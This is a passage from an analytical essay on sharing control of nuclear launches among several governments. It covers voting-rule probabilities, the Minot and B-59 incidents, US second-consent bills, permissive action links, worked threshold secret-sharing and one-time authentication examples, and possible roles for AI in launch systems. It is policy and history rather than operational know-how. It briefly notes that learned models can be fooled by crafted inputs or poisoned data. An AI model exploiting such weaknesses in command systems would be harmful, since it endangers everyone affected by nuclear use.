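The US Air Force showed how wrong that can be in 2007, when crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber that was supposed to carry unarmed ones. Handlers in the storage area should have checked the missiles against a schedule, but the schedule was out of date. The ground crew should have waited for that inspection to finish and looked through small glass portholes to see whether the warheads were real, but they did neither. The driver called in the missiles'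 identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them. The navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. The bomber flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded on the runway for nine hours before anyone noticed, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours.

Anderson attributes this to people slacking off when they know that others are checking too. The airmen had also replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, so one bad habit weakened several checks at once. Heads of government voting on a launch would surely pay more attention than crews doing a routine transfer. But they could still share a source of error, such as a false radar track, or defer to an ally who seemed better informed.

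Even a small shared error removes most of unanimity's advantage over a majority rule. Suppose that in one unjustified case out of a hundred, the same false alarm convinces all five governments, and that in the other 99 they err independently, as before. The chance of wrongful approval rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100 under unanimity, and to about 1 in 54 under the three-of-five rule. Unanimity goes from being more than 800 times safer than a majority to less than twice as safe. Giving some voters different information would reduce the risk much more than adding voters, which would help very little.

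The best-known case of one person's refusal preventing nuclear use took place aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine surface. In the usual version, which Anderson repeats, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused.

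The evidence for a formal vote is weak. Much of the story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. In his account, published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), the captain, Savitsky, raged about sinking the Americans, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov describes Savitsky taking advice but doesn't describe anyone casting a veto.

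Two other crew members, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. In their accounts, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used and Peace News summarises, an American aircraft fired tracer rounds close to the submarine and dropped blinding flares. Savitsky hurried below and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The signals officer, following him down, got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw an American destroyer flashing an apology and shouted down to stop the preparations.

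The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, has a similar account from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. Ketov added that Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. But Ketov did not witness the exchange on the conning tower, and neither did Orlov, Leonenko or Mikhailov. Arkhipov did, but in a 1997 talk he avoided the subject of nuclear use and left out his own part. He conceded only that the captain might have dived believing he was under attack.

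Sources also disagree about whose consent Savitsky needed. Peace News treats it as known that he needed the consent of both other officers. According to The National Interest's *Exposed*, the captain and the political officer could normally have approved a launch together, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. Russian records of the operation remain classified, so nobody can settle the matter yet.

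Arkhipov probably helped prevent a nuclear attack, but if the later accounts are right, he could do so because he saw a signal that Savitsky, the captain, had missed. A second voter who had stayed in the control room with Savitsky might well have agreed with Savitsky. This strengthens the case for a multinational rule in which the partners have their own sensors.

### The deterrence objection

Critics of a shared veto worry that an attacker who knows retaliation requires a foreign government's consent may hope that consent will never come. If the attacker itself held a veto, it could block retaliation. Under a unanimity rule that included both the United States and Russia, for example, neither could retaliate against the other without the other's permission. Such a rule might suit rivals who had given up threatening each other, but it would end nuclear deterrence between them.

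An enemy could also kill, bribe or frighten a friendly partner's leaders. A government that has not yet been attacked might hesitate to approve a retaliatory strike if the enemy had threatened to attack it next. The probabilities in the worked example omit these risks because they treat refusals as random, honest mistakes, whereas a real attacker would look for the weakest member.

Under unanimity, one intimidated government reduces the chance of a justified launch from 0.59 to zero. Under the three-of-five rule, the chance is still 0.95 if one member is certain to refuse and 0.73 if two are. It falls to zero only if a third refuses. An attacker who expects retaliation with probability 0.73 still has a very strong reason not to attack, so the objection is much stronger against unanimity than against a majority rule. Under the rule that also requires the owner's consent, however, an enemy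 can still block a launch by killing everyone in the owner's government who could give it.

Requiring consent from several capitals lengthens the communication links to commanders in the field and gives an enemy more places to cut them. Anderson describes American concern from the late 1970s that a Soviet decapitation strike, aimed at the leadership, might leave the arsenal "intact but useless". Planners also feared that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would cut the links to field commanders.

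#### Requiring consent only for first use

One reply is to let each country retaliate on its own and require consent from its partners only for a first strike. An enemy would then gain nothing by killing or frightening a partner before attacking. The country would still need consent for an unprovoked strike, when there is time to consult.

If the voting rule lets a state retaliate alone, that state must hold everything it needs to fire, and it could use the same codes and missiles for a first strike. Its leader could launch one after falsely announcing that an attack had begun, or after sincerely believing a false warning. A state could reduce this problem by keeping a few submarines under national control for retaliation and placing the rest of its weapons under the shared lock. That would rule out a large first strike, but not a smaller one from the submarines.

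Requiring consent for first use would also weaken deterrence for allies. The United States and NATO have always kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to deter a conventional attack. Giving a veto to partners who dislike that option would make it less believable, as NATO's consensus rule may already do.

#### Releasing the lock after nuclear explosions

The lock could stop requiring the partners' consent only once sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on a member's territory, rather than on a leader's word that an attack had begun. The member's own leaders could then decide whether to retaliate. Russia's Perimetr system has a similar condition.

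Such a rule means giving up launch on warning and absorbing a first strike. William Perry, the former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that deterrence does not need an immediate response. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, gives them some support in his interview with Knight-Boyle, although he opposes taking land-based missiles off alert. He says launching on warning matters mainly in a surprise attack on forces at their everyday readiness, because in a crisis more submarines would already be at sea and more bombers on alert. Knight-Boyle points out that an enemy could see those preparations as a threat.

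Detonations are also an imperfect trigger. An enemy might destroy much of a nuclear force with conventional weapons without activating the trigger. A terrorist bomb or an accident could activate it when no state had attacked, and would return sole control to a shocked government that might not know whom to blame. The designers could require several detonations, but an attacker could then use one fewer than the required number.

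#### Consenting in advance

Partners could also approve retaliation in advance for specified circumstances, or name successors to vote if their leaders die. At national level, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes between delegating authority to commanders in advance for particular situations and "devolution", which passes authority to someone else if the leader is lost.

Naming successors helps a command system survive the killing of its leaders, and the voting rule can require more successors than leaders to agree. In Anderson's example, any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon after the prime minister's assassination. But every successor is another person to bribe or deceive, and a false report of the leader's death could put the backup rule into effect.

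Consent given in advance has the more serious flaw, because a partner can't weigh circumstances that haven't arisen yet. The list of circumstances it covers could also grow too long, as it did in Canada's 1965 agreement with the United States. Partners might also have to send their codes in advance and rely on a later signal to activate them, which would complicate the lock.

### When a member falls silent

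The designers also have to decide what happens when a government does not answer. Its leaders may be dead or still arguing, an enemy may have cut the line, or a cable may have failed. If the system counts silence as refusal, the weapons stay locked in all these cases. If it counts silence as consent, the deaths of one government's leaders cannot block retaliation, but a broken link also removes that government's check on a launch.

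Counting silence as consent could allow a unilateral launch. A state that wants to fire alone has the weapons on its own soil and probably controls much of the communications equipment around them. It could jam or disconnect its partners' communications, and the system would record their silence as four approvals. Under a unanimity rule, the probability of an unjustified launch would then rise from 0.00001 to 0.1, the figure for one government acting alone. Leaving silent members out of the count would also allow a unilateral launch, because that state could make itself the only voter.

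The B-59 incident is another reason not to treat silence as evidence of war. The submarine had been out of contact since 25 October, and the last news its crew had received suggested that fighting might be about to start. With no further news, Savitsky assumed that war had begun.

Britain made the opposite choice for its submarines. Anderson explains that the government feared the American approach could leave a submarine commander unable to arm his missiles after an attack killed the national leadership. The boat's officers therefore control the arming material, which is kept in safes on board with the prime minister's letter. If they lose contact with the government and agree to fire, they can. This preserves the ability to retaliate very well, but it depends on the officers judging correctly that their country has been destroyed. Foreign partners would have far less reason than Britain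 to trust British crews with that judgement.

A shared system should therefore stay locked when members stop responding, and use other measures to reduce the risk that it cannot launch when needed. After a fixed delay, an unresponsive government's vote could pass to a deputy in another country, over a separate link. If a launch required three of five votes, the system could lose two members and still act. Neither measure would be enough for a state that had to fire within minutes. Members would need forces that could survive an attack and wait, perhaps for a day or more, before firing. A government without such forces would be right to refuse a rule that keeps the system locked.

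### A second consent inside one country

For decades the United States has debated the more modest change of requiring the president to get another American's agreement before a launch. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright tried to bar presidents from using nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war (Whitlark 2019). The idea came back during Donald Trump's first term. In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on launch authority, the first by either house's foreign affairs committee in 41 years.

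In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed that two officials certify any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either official could delegate this task. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack.

Betts and Waxman argue that certification would do more than restrain a reckless president. It would reassure officers who might otherwise refuse a proper order because it looked irrational, and it would expose a false order injected by an aide or a hacker. If the officials refused to certify an order, the officers would have a clear legal basis for disobeying it. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt the procedure itself, with legislation as the fallback.

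Two bills in Congress take up parts of the same idea.

| Proposal | Whose agreement the president would need | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary and attorney general, or people they designate | Enemy attack |
| Bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu | Congress, through a declaration of war that expressly allows nuclear use | A nuclear attack on the United States |
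| Bill by Representative Scott Peters | Defence secretary, who must certify to congressional leaders, within the seven days before a strike, that the decision is valid and legal | A declared war; an earlier attack on the United States or a listed ally |

Knight-Boyle objects that presidents have often used force without a declaration of war, and that limiting a commander in chief during a war already under way could be unconstitutional. Knight-Boyle also argues that giving unelected officials an effective veto is hard to defend democratically, and that lawyers could dispute whether an "enemy attack" had begun while the time to respond ran out. Betts and Waxman answer that their exception removes the problem of delay, but it does so only when everyone agrees that it applies.

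Independence is a problem here too. If the president and the defence secretary each had the error rates of the five governments and judged separately, an unjustified launch would go ahead with probability 0.01. But the president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss him. If the secretary went along with the president half the time and judged for himself the other half, the probability would rise to 0.055. Requiring his consent would then remove less than half of the 0.1 risk from the president deciding alone. Congress is more independent, but it is much slower and may not be able to meet in a crisis.

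Some critics would leave the present system alone. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits it with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is hard to interpret, because presidents had also delegated launch authority to commanders for much of the period, and nobody knows how a two-person rule would have performed. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, trusted the existing checks much less. He thought a president could definitely succeed in ordering an unprovoked strike, especially by choosing a prepared option against a recognised enemy such as Russia or China, because the system's designers built it to carry out orders quickly. A certification rule would matter most if Blair was right and General Kehler's trust in senior officers was misplaced.

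None of these proposals has become law. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, saw no legislative solution after the 2017 hearing. The Markey–Lieu bill lacked enough support from both parties. Markey reintroduced it in January 2025. It was still with the Foreign Relations Committee in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Peters bill went to committee in May 2025 and had moved no further by that December, according to congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

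Public unease has not changed this. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (Common Dreams, 30 October 2026) reported one such appeal. Congress is very unlikely to approve a treaty that gives a foreign government a say in launch decisions if it will not give one to a second American.

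## Building the lock: coded weapons and divided keys

To enforce a voting rule, the partners need a lock that stays shut until enough of them agree. Ukraine had no such lock because Moscow held all the launch codes. The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and mathematicians have known since 1979 how to divide a code among several holders so that none of them can use it alone. A shared system would combine these two techniques.

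### A lock meant for allies

The United States developed the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, because it worried about weapons in allied hands. In the early 1960s NATO commands held about 7,000 American nuclear weapons, and only small American guard units kept many of them from the host country's forces. *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, on what visitors had seen at air bases in Germany and Turkey. Armed aircraft stood on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Agnew, one of the visitors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

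Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. Anderson's chapter presents them as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis came four months later, in October. The *NSAM List*, an index of Kennedy's national security directives, includes an earlier one, from April 1961, on protecting the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both the order and the advice from Wiesner on which Kennedy acted. Wiesner thought a lock might serve any of four purposes, each harder to achieve than the one before:

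- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing American or allied forces from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it

He believed existing safeguards already dealt, at least in part, with the deranged individual. Completely protecting a seized weapon was beyond the technology of the time. A multinational lock would have to meet an even harder requirement, because the government it is meant to restrain would already have the weapon.

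Wiesner costed five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, would have locked only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, at $23.4 million, which covered all the American nuclear weapons sent to NATO, including those assigned to American forces. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

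*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reports that the armed forces strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that a weapon might fail when they needed it. They accepted the locks once they saw that locked weapons could be placed closer to the front line, since Soviet troops who captured one could not use it. Even so, installation was slow, and some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974.

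Installing a lock also did not guarantee that it restrained anyone. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, and that releasing it to the American officer guarding the weapon would restore the old state of readiness and control. Bruce Blair, the command expert, said that Strategic Air Command left the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 while telling presidents and defence secretaries otherwise. Anderson adds that others think this applied only to a different code. Either way, foreign partners would be unwise to accept an assurance that a lock was working. They would want to set part of the code themselves and see that the lock did not open without it.

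### Where consent fits in the weapon

American designers follow a rule that Anderson summarises as "authorization, environment, intent". A warhead should detonate only if three requirements are met. The president or a lawful successor must have authorised its use. The weapon must have sensed the conditions it would meet on the way to a target, such as weightlessness for a missile warhead or extreme acceleration for an artillery shell. And the officer commanding the aircraft, ship or other unit must give an unambiguous order to use it.

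*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, explains how modern weapons check for intent and environment. Each check depends on a pattern of electrical pulses, chosen because lightning, static electricity or a fire would almost never produce it. A person has to enter the pattern for intent, which the weapon cannot store, although it may store the pattern for the right trajectory. Designers must keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each serious accident.

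These safety signals don't need to be secret, and Bellovin notes that the pattern for intent is unclassified. They guard against accidents but don't stop a person who intends to fire. The PAL is meant to stop that person, so the partners' consent belongs in the authorisation step, and the two safety signals could stay as they are. An automated system that collected the partners' votes would then supply only one of the three things a warhead needs, and a human officer would still have to supply the intent.

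A foreign partner would also want a shared lock to be inside the warhead, because a lock on the missile would do nothing if the owner moved the warhead to another missile. The Department of Defense defines a PAL more broadly, as a device inside a weapon system or attached to it, and says that not every American weapon has every control feature.

### Dividing a code

The obvious way to share a code between two teams is to give each team half. The American military did this with some weapons, according to Gustavus Simmons's paper *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*. Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and presented the paper at a cryptography conference in 1989. The code had four symbols, and each team knew two of them. If the symbols were digits, an outsider would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing the code, but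 a member of either team would have one chance in 100.

A threshold scheme removes the insider's advantage by dividing a secret code into pieces, called shares, among n holders. Any k of them can rebuild the code together, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented such schemes independently in 1979. Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

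Suppose the code is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. The person setting up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 5, and writes down the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The code is the line's value at x = 0. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that anyone who gets a number outside the range 0 to 16 adds or subtracts 17 until it falls inside.

The holders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3. The first is 7 + 5 = 12. The second is 7 + 10 = 17, which becomes 0, and the third is 7 + 15 = 22, which becomes 5. Each holder also knows the value of x for their share. Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0.

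| Shares combined | Slope of the line | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (at x = 1) and 0 (at x = 2) | 0 − 12 = −12, which becomes 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| 0 (at x = 2) and 5 (at x = 3) | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 10 = −10, which becomes 7 |
| 12 (at x = 1) and 5 (at x = 3) | (5 − 12) ÷ 2 = −7 ÷ 2, which becomes 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |

The first holder, acting alone, knows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the code were 0, the slope would have to be 12. If it were 1, the slope would have to be 11, and so on. Each of the 17 possible codes fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. Her chance of guessing the code is one in 17, the same as a stranger's.

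The clock arithmetic is essential. In ordinary arithmetic the second share would be 17, and its holder would know that 17 equals the code plus twice a whole number, so the code must be odd. Modulo 17 this clue disappears, because subtracting 17 can turn an odd number into an even one. The modulus is prime so that the division in the last row of the table always has exactly one answer.

A real system would use a much larger prime to make guessing impractical. For a three-of-five rule, the dealer would hand out five points on a curve with an x² term instead of a line, since it takes three points to determine such a curve. Blakley's version uses geometry in more dimensions and can give some ranks more power than others. In Anderson's rule for ministers and generals, the code is the point where a line crosses an axis. Each minister gets a point on the line, and each general gets a point on a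 plane that contains the line. Two ministers can find the line, while three generals, or two generals and a minister, can find the plane. The plane crosses the axis at the same point as the line, so either group can find the code.

### Making each nation necessary

The holders in a simple threshold scheme are interchangeable, so under a two-of-three rule two countries could unlock the third country's weapons. Simmons listed "multinational controls of treaty controlled actions" among the uses for his work, but stressed that the parties in such cases have different and often competing aims, so none of them may stand in for another.

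Addition is enough to enforce this between two countries. If the code is again 7, one nation can hold 3 and the other 4, and the lock opens only if the two numbers it receives add up to 7 (modulo 17, as before). The nation with 3 knows nothing about the code, because the other number could be anything from 0 to 16. This rule also needs no dealer who knows the whole code, because each nation can choose its own number at random and enter it privately when they set up the lock.

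Each nation can then divide its own number among its officers. The nation that holds 3 might use the line 3 + 2x and give three officers the values 5, 7 and 9. Any two of them can rebuild the 3, so the nation can still vote if one officer is ill or dead, and no single officer can vote for the country. Even if all three conspired, they could recover only the 3. The other nation could divide its 4 by a different rule, such as one that always requires a civilian.

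The same method can enforce the most attractive voting rule from the worked example with five governments, in which the weapon's owner and any two of the other four members must agree. The owner keeps the 3. The dealer divides the 4 among the other members with the line 4 + 6x, which gives them 10, 16, 5 and 11. Any two of these numbers are enough to recover the 4, and adding the owner's 3 gives 7. The owner cannot fire the weapon without two other members, and they cannot fire it without the owner even if all four agree.

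*Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (Simmons, 1991) describes almost the same arrangement, in which the United States would keep a veto over some action controlled by treaty and at least two of its three allies would also have to agree. Simmons's 1989 paper includes a scheme for the United States and the Soviet Union in which at least two members of each country's control team must take part. He then added the United Nations as a third party and let any two of the three act, which would allow the United Nations and one superpower to overrule the other.

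Simmons wrote that the action in these examples might be the subject of the treaty itself or merely part of checking that the parties were complying with it. He did not say it was a nuclear launch, but he took the underlying methods from the control of American weapons, and the mathematics is the same whatever the code unlocks.

### Handing out shares before a crisis

In 1989 Simmons mainly studied how a commander could delegate a launch decision without giving up control too early. He imagined a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime, only their superior commander should be able to unlock the missiles. In a crisis, when an attack might kill him, he should be able to let any two of the twelve unlock them. If he waited until the crisis to send the officers their shares, he would have to get twelve secret numbers safely through congested and damaged communications to people who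 had never used them before.

His solution was to hand out the shares in peacetime and hold back one further piece of information. Until the commander sends it, the twelve officers have no better chance of unlocking the missiles than an outsider who guesses, even if they pool everything they have. After that, any two of them can unlock the missiles.

Clock arithmetic shows how this can work. Suppose the launch code is 15 and the officers' shares rebuild only the number 7. The commander holds back the number 8. When he sends it, any two officers can compute 7 + 8 = 15. Until then, they know the 7, but the code could still be any of the 17 possibilities. Simmons used a cipher instead of addition, so that the same shares could release different codes for different missiles, depending on what the commander sent.

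This would suit partners in different countries. They could send their officers' shares by courier in quiet times, so that a vote in a crisis would take only one short message from each capital. Partners who wanted to approve retaliation in advance could deposit everything except the last number. Whoever held that number would decide whether the agreed circumstances had arrived, so the owner could not be allowed to hold it.

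Withdrawing consent is harder, because people who have learned a code cannot be made to forget it. Simmons pointed out that if a battery stands down from an alert, the missile must switch to a new code and the next activating message must change to match, whether or not anyone used the old code. He suggested codes that change automatically, perhaps once a day, or a list of codes stored in the missile's controller. A multinational lock would also need codes that change. Otherwise, if the partners approved a launch and the owner then called it off, the owner would have permanent control of the weapon.

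### What the mathematics cannot prevent

Simmons calls a threshold scheme "perfect" if people without enough shares have no better chance of finding the secret than outsiders do, and "unconditionally secure" if this remains true however much computing power they have. The line modulo 17 meets both definitions. A faster computer could list the 17 possible codes more quickly, but a single share would not help it choose between them.

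This guarantee covers only the code, not whether the holders vote honestly or willingly. A government could pretend to consent by entering a false number. If the holder of 12 in the two-of-three example entered 13, and the second holder entered the correct 0, the calculation would give 9 and the weapon would stay locked. Under a unanimity rule, this would only make the government's veto secret, since it could have refused openly. Under a majority rule, it could block a launch that enough members had approved. In another paper, Simmons described a method that lets the holders check, with high probability, that they have rebuilt the right secret, even when they have no other way of knowing what it is.

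A share also works if someone forces its holder to enter it. Making such coercion harder usually makes it easier to block a launch by killing holders. In a two-of-twelve scheme, an enemy has to coerce only two people to fire the weapon but kill eleven to disable it. If all twelve had to agree, the enemy would have to coerce all twelve to fire it but kill only one to disable it. Anderson also warns that the death of a commander must not leave his deputy with both halves of a key, which could easily happen if each government planned its succession without considering the others.

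The most serious weakness is that the state that built the weapon may be able to refit it. Confidence in the locks has grown since Wiesner's time. Anderson quotes a later assessment that even someone with a stolen American weapon, its drawings and the technical skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. But that assessment is about a thief, whereas the state that owns a weapon runs the laboratory, trains the technicians and regularly opens the weapon for maintenance. It could also build a new warhead without the shared lock.

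The locking system must also let technicians do maintenance without learning the codes that would fire the weapon. In a national system, their superiors are free to hold both the maintenance and firing codes. In a shared system, an owner that could replace the lock during maintenance might be able to launch without its partners, so the partners would need to control or at least observe that work. The lock would then prevent a sudden launch by a leader who had not prepared for it, but it would only delay a government willing to take months to replace the locks.

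### Sharing the technology with other states

Nuclear states sometimes help their rivals keep weapons under control. Ding (2024) notes in *Keep your enemies safer* that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. In 1971 the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union, which declined. Bellovin reports that the Soviets preferred to rely on people watching other people, with the military, the KGB and a political officer each taking part. China asked for the technology in the 1990s. Bellovin did not know whether the United States had offered it to France, Israel, India or Pakistan.

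The argument for sharing lock technology is that an unauthorised launch anywhere could start a war that affects everyone, and a better lock in another country makes such a launch less likely. Anderson says that the United States has at times been ready to offer command technology even to potentially hostile states for this reason. He would rather Pakistan had good controls than risk a fanatical mid-level officer using one of its weapons.

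However, a transfer of this kind gives the supplier no veto. The receiving state sets its own codes, and the lock helps its leaders control their own forces. If Pakistan's leaders had perfect locks, they could still order a launch without asking anyone. So past offers show that rivals can share an interest in preventing unauthorised launches, but they are weak evidence that rivals would accept a lock against unilateral ones.

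A shared lock would also require openness that the 1971 offer did not, and the Soviet Union refused even that offer. Each partner would need to know enough about the device to be sure it had no hidden way around the vote, and the owner would worry that the device could disable its weapons or reveal their location. Designers of authenticated sensors for nuclear test treaties met the same distrust, because each side suspected that the other's equipment might do more than it was supposed to. The problem is worse with a PAL because the lock sits inside a weapon whose design the owner wants to keep secret.

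### When the cryptography around the lock fails

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and gave no methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

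Nobody has said publicly that the findings affect nuclear systems, but the findings do show which parts of a shared lock depend on assumptions that could fail. Much of the cryptography on the internet uses a pair of related numbers called keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Other people use the public key to encrypt messages that only the owner can read, or to check a digital signature that only the owner could have made. This security depends on the assumption that calculating the private key from the public one would take impossibly long, which a new mathematical method could disprove.

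In the Sandia report *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, Forden (2019) proposed using such keys in the warheads themselves. Each warhead would produce its own private key when needed from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip, so there would be no stored copy for hackers to steal. The command centre would encrypt a launch order with the warhead's public key and authenticate it with its own private key. This would protect well against theft, but an enemy who could calculate the command centre's private key from its public key could forge an order that the warhead would accept.

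It is unclear how far existing weapons rely on this kind of cryptography. In 2004 Bellovin found no sign of it in deployed PALs, whose codes of six or twelve digits were too short for any known public-key system. He mentioned a prototype from the late 1980s that never entered service. Anderson later wrote that American systems use public-key methods for a related purpose, so that technicians who learn the code for one weapon cannot work out the master code.

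The security of a threshold scheme does not depend on a calculation being hard. Someone who holds one share of the line modulo 17 faces 17 equally likely codes, whatever algorithms an AI discovers. The same applies to the split into 3 and 4. Simmons's version of the prepositioned scheme is more exposed to such discoveries because its last step depends on a cipher. The version that uses addition avoids this weakness as long as the commander uses each activating number only once.

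The danger is in the messages between the partners. If a government sent its share to the lock over a link with broken encryption, an enemy could read it, and could rebuild the code after collecting enough shares. More directly, a forged message from a president might persuade that country's officers to enter their shares. If the lock accepted signed votes instead of shares, a forger could cast the votes himself.

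In a shared system, the forger might well be a member. The owner of the weapons would have the strongest motive to forge its partners' consent, and a nuclear power's intelligence service might learn about a weakness long before anyone else. The two companies told the US government about their findings before the public. If a shared lock had depended on the affected algorithms, one member would have known about the weakness while most of the others did not.

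Authentication can be as strong as the threshold scheme. Anderson describes how the needs of nuclear command led to a theory of one-time authentication codes, whose security does not depend on the attacker's computing power. A straight line works here too. Suppose a partner and the lock share a secret line, 2 + 9x modulo 17, with x = 1 meaning refusal and x = 2 meaning consent. To refuse, the partner sends the word "refuse" with the line's value at x = 1, which is 11. An enemy who intercepts this message needs the value at x = 2 to change it to "consent". That value is 3, but to the enemy all 17 possible values are equally likely. With a large prime in place of 17, the chance of a successful forgery becomes negligible.

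Each line can be used for only one message, so the partners would have to prepare a supply in advance, deliver it by hand and guard it at both ends. That would be far too cumbersome for the internet, but it is a small burden for a handful of governments that hope never to vote. They would already need couriers and safes for their shares.

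## Deciding what the machine may do

A threshold scheme can enforce a vote with little more than simple arithmetic. Anyone who wants an automated system, let alone artificial intelligence, in a shared arrangement therefore has to explain what it would do that a threshold scheme cannot.

The machine could have one of four roles. An adviser gives information or recommendations to the people who vote. An interlock blocks a launch until set conditions hold, but cannot start one. An arbiter certifies that circumstances named in the agreement have occurred, such as nuclear explosions on a member's territory, and this certification changes who may launch. An executor can fire the weapons itself.

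The software could be a fixed program, which follows rules people wrote in advance, or a learned model, which a computer has derived from data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that fixed programs have run autopilots and parts of nuclear operations for decades. They are dependable in predictable settings but perform poorly in situations their programmers did not foresee. Learned models can find patterns for which nobody has written a rule, but they can also behave in ways nobody intended. An enemy can fool them with specially made inputs or corrupt their training data.

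| Role | Who could still launch alone | What a malfunction does | Would a fixed program serve as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Anyone who could before | Misleads the voters, perhaps all of them at once | Often not, when there is a lot of messy data to sift |
| Interlock | Nobody, unless the owner can bypass or alter it | Blocks an approved launch, or accepts votes that nobody cast | Yes, and partners could check it more easily |
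| Arbiter | The owner, once the machine has certified the conditions, rightly or wrongly | Returns sole control by mistake, or withholds it after a real attack | Yes for things that sensors can measure, such as explosions |
| Executor | The machine, and anyone who can switch it on or change its settings | Starts a nuclear war, or fails to retaliate | It would be more predictable, but a fault would be just as deadly |

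### Advising and blocking

An advisory system can't stop a unilateral launch, because a leader who has the codes can ignore it, but it can make a wrongful launch more likely. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces and show Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted what the leaders already feared, and the program's output reinforced those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them readier to trust its figures. VRYAN was far simpler than today's learned models, so keeping an advisory system simple does not protect it from bad data.

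If five governments relied on the same AI adviser, they would share its mistakes. As in the earlier voting example, even a rare shared error would undo most of the benefit of requiring everyone's consent. Each partner that wants machine advice should therefore have its own system, using different data where possible. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, thinks the most consequential AI risks in nuclear operations may lie in what commanders come to believe rather than in any direct authority AI has over the weapons. That seems plausible, since governments have been much more willing to buy AI for analysis than to give it a role in launch orders.

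An interlock directly affects the risk of unilateral launch. Suppose a launch requires consent from the owner of the weapons and any two of four partners, with the same illustrative error rates as before, and a computer counts the votes. If the computer works perfectly, a justified launch goes ahead with probability 0.897 and an unjustified one with probability 0.0052. If it wrongly blocks a launch one time in a hundred, the probability for a justified launch falls to 0.888. If it instead wrongly allows a launch on the owner's vote alone one time in a hundred, the probability for an unjustified launch rises to 0.0062. Neither fault changes the probabilities much, because each matters only when someone has asked for a launch.

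If an executor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of firing by mistake, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch over thirty years would be about 1.1 per cent. Few engineers would promise a daily risk that low for a system that nobody can test under real conditions.

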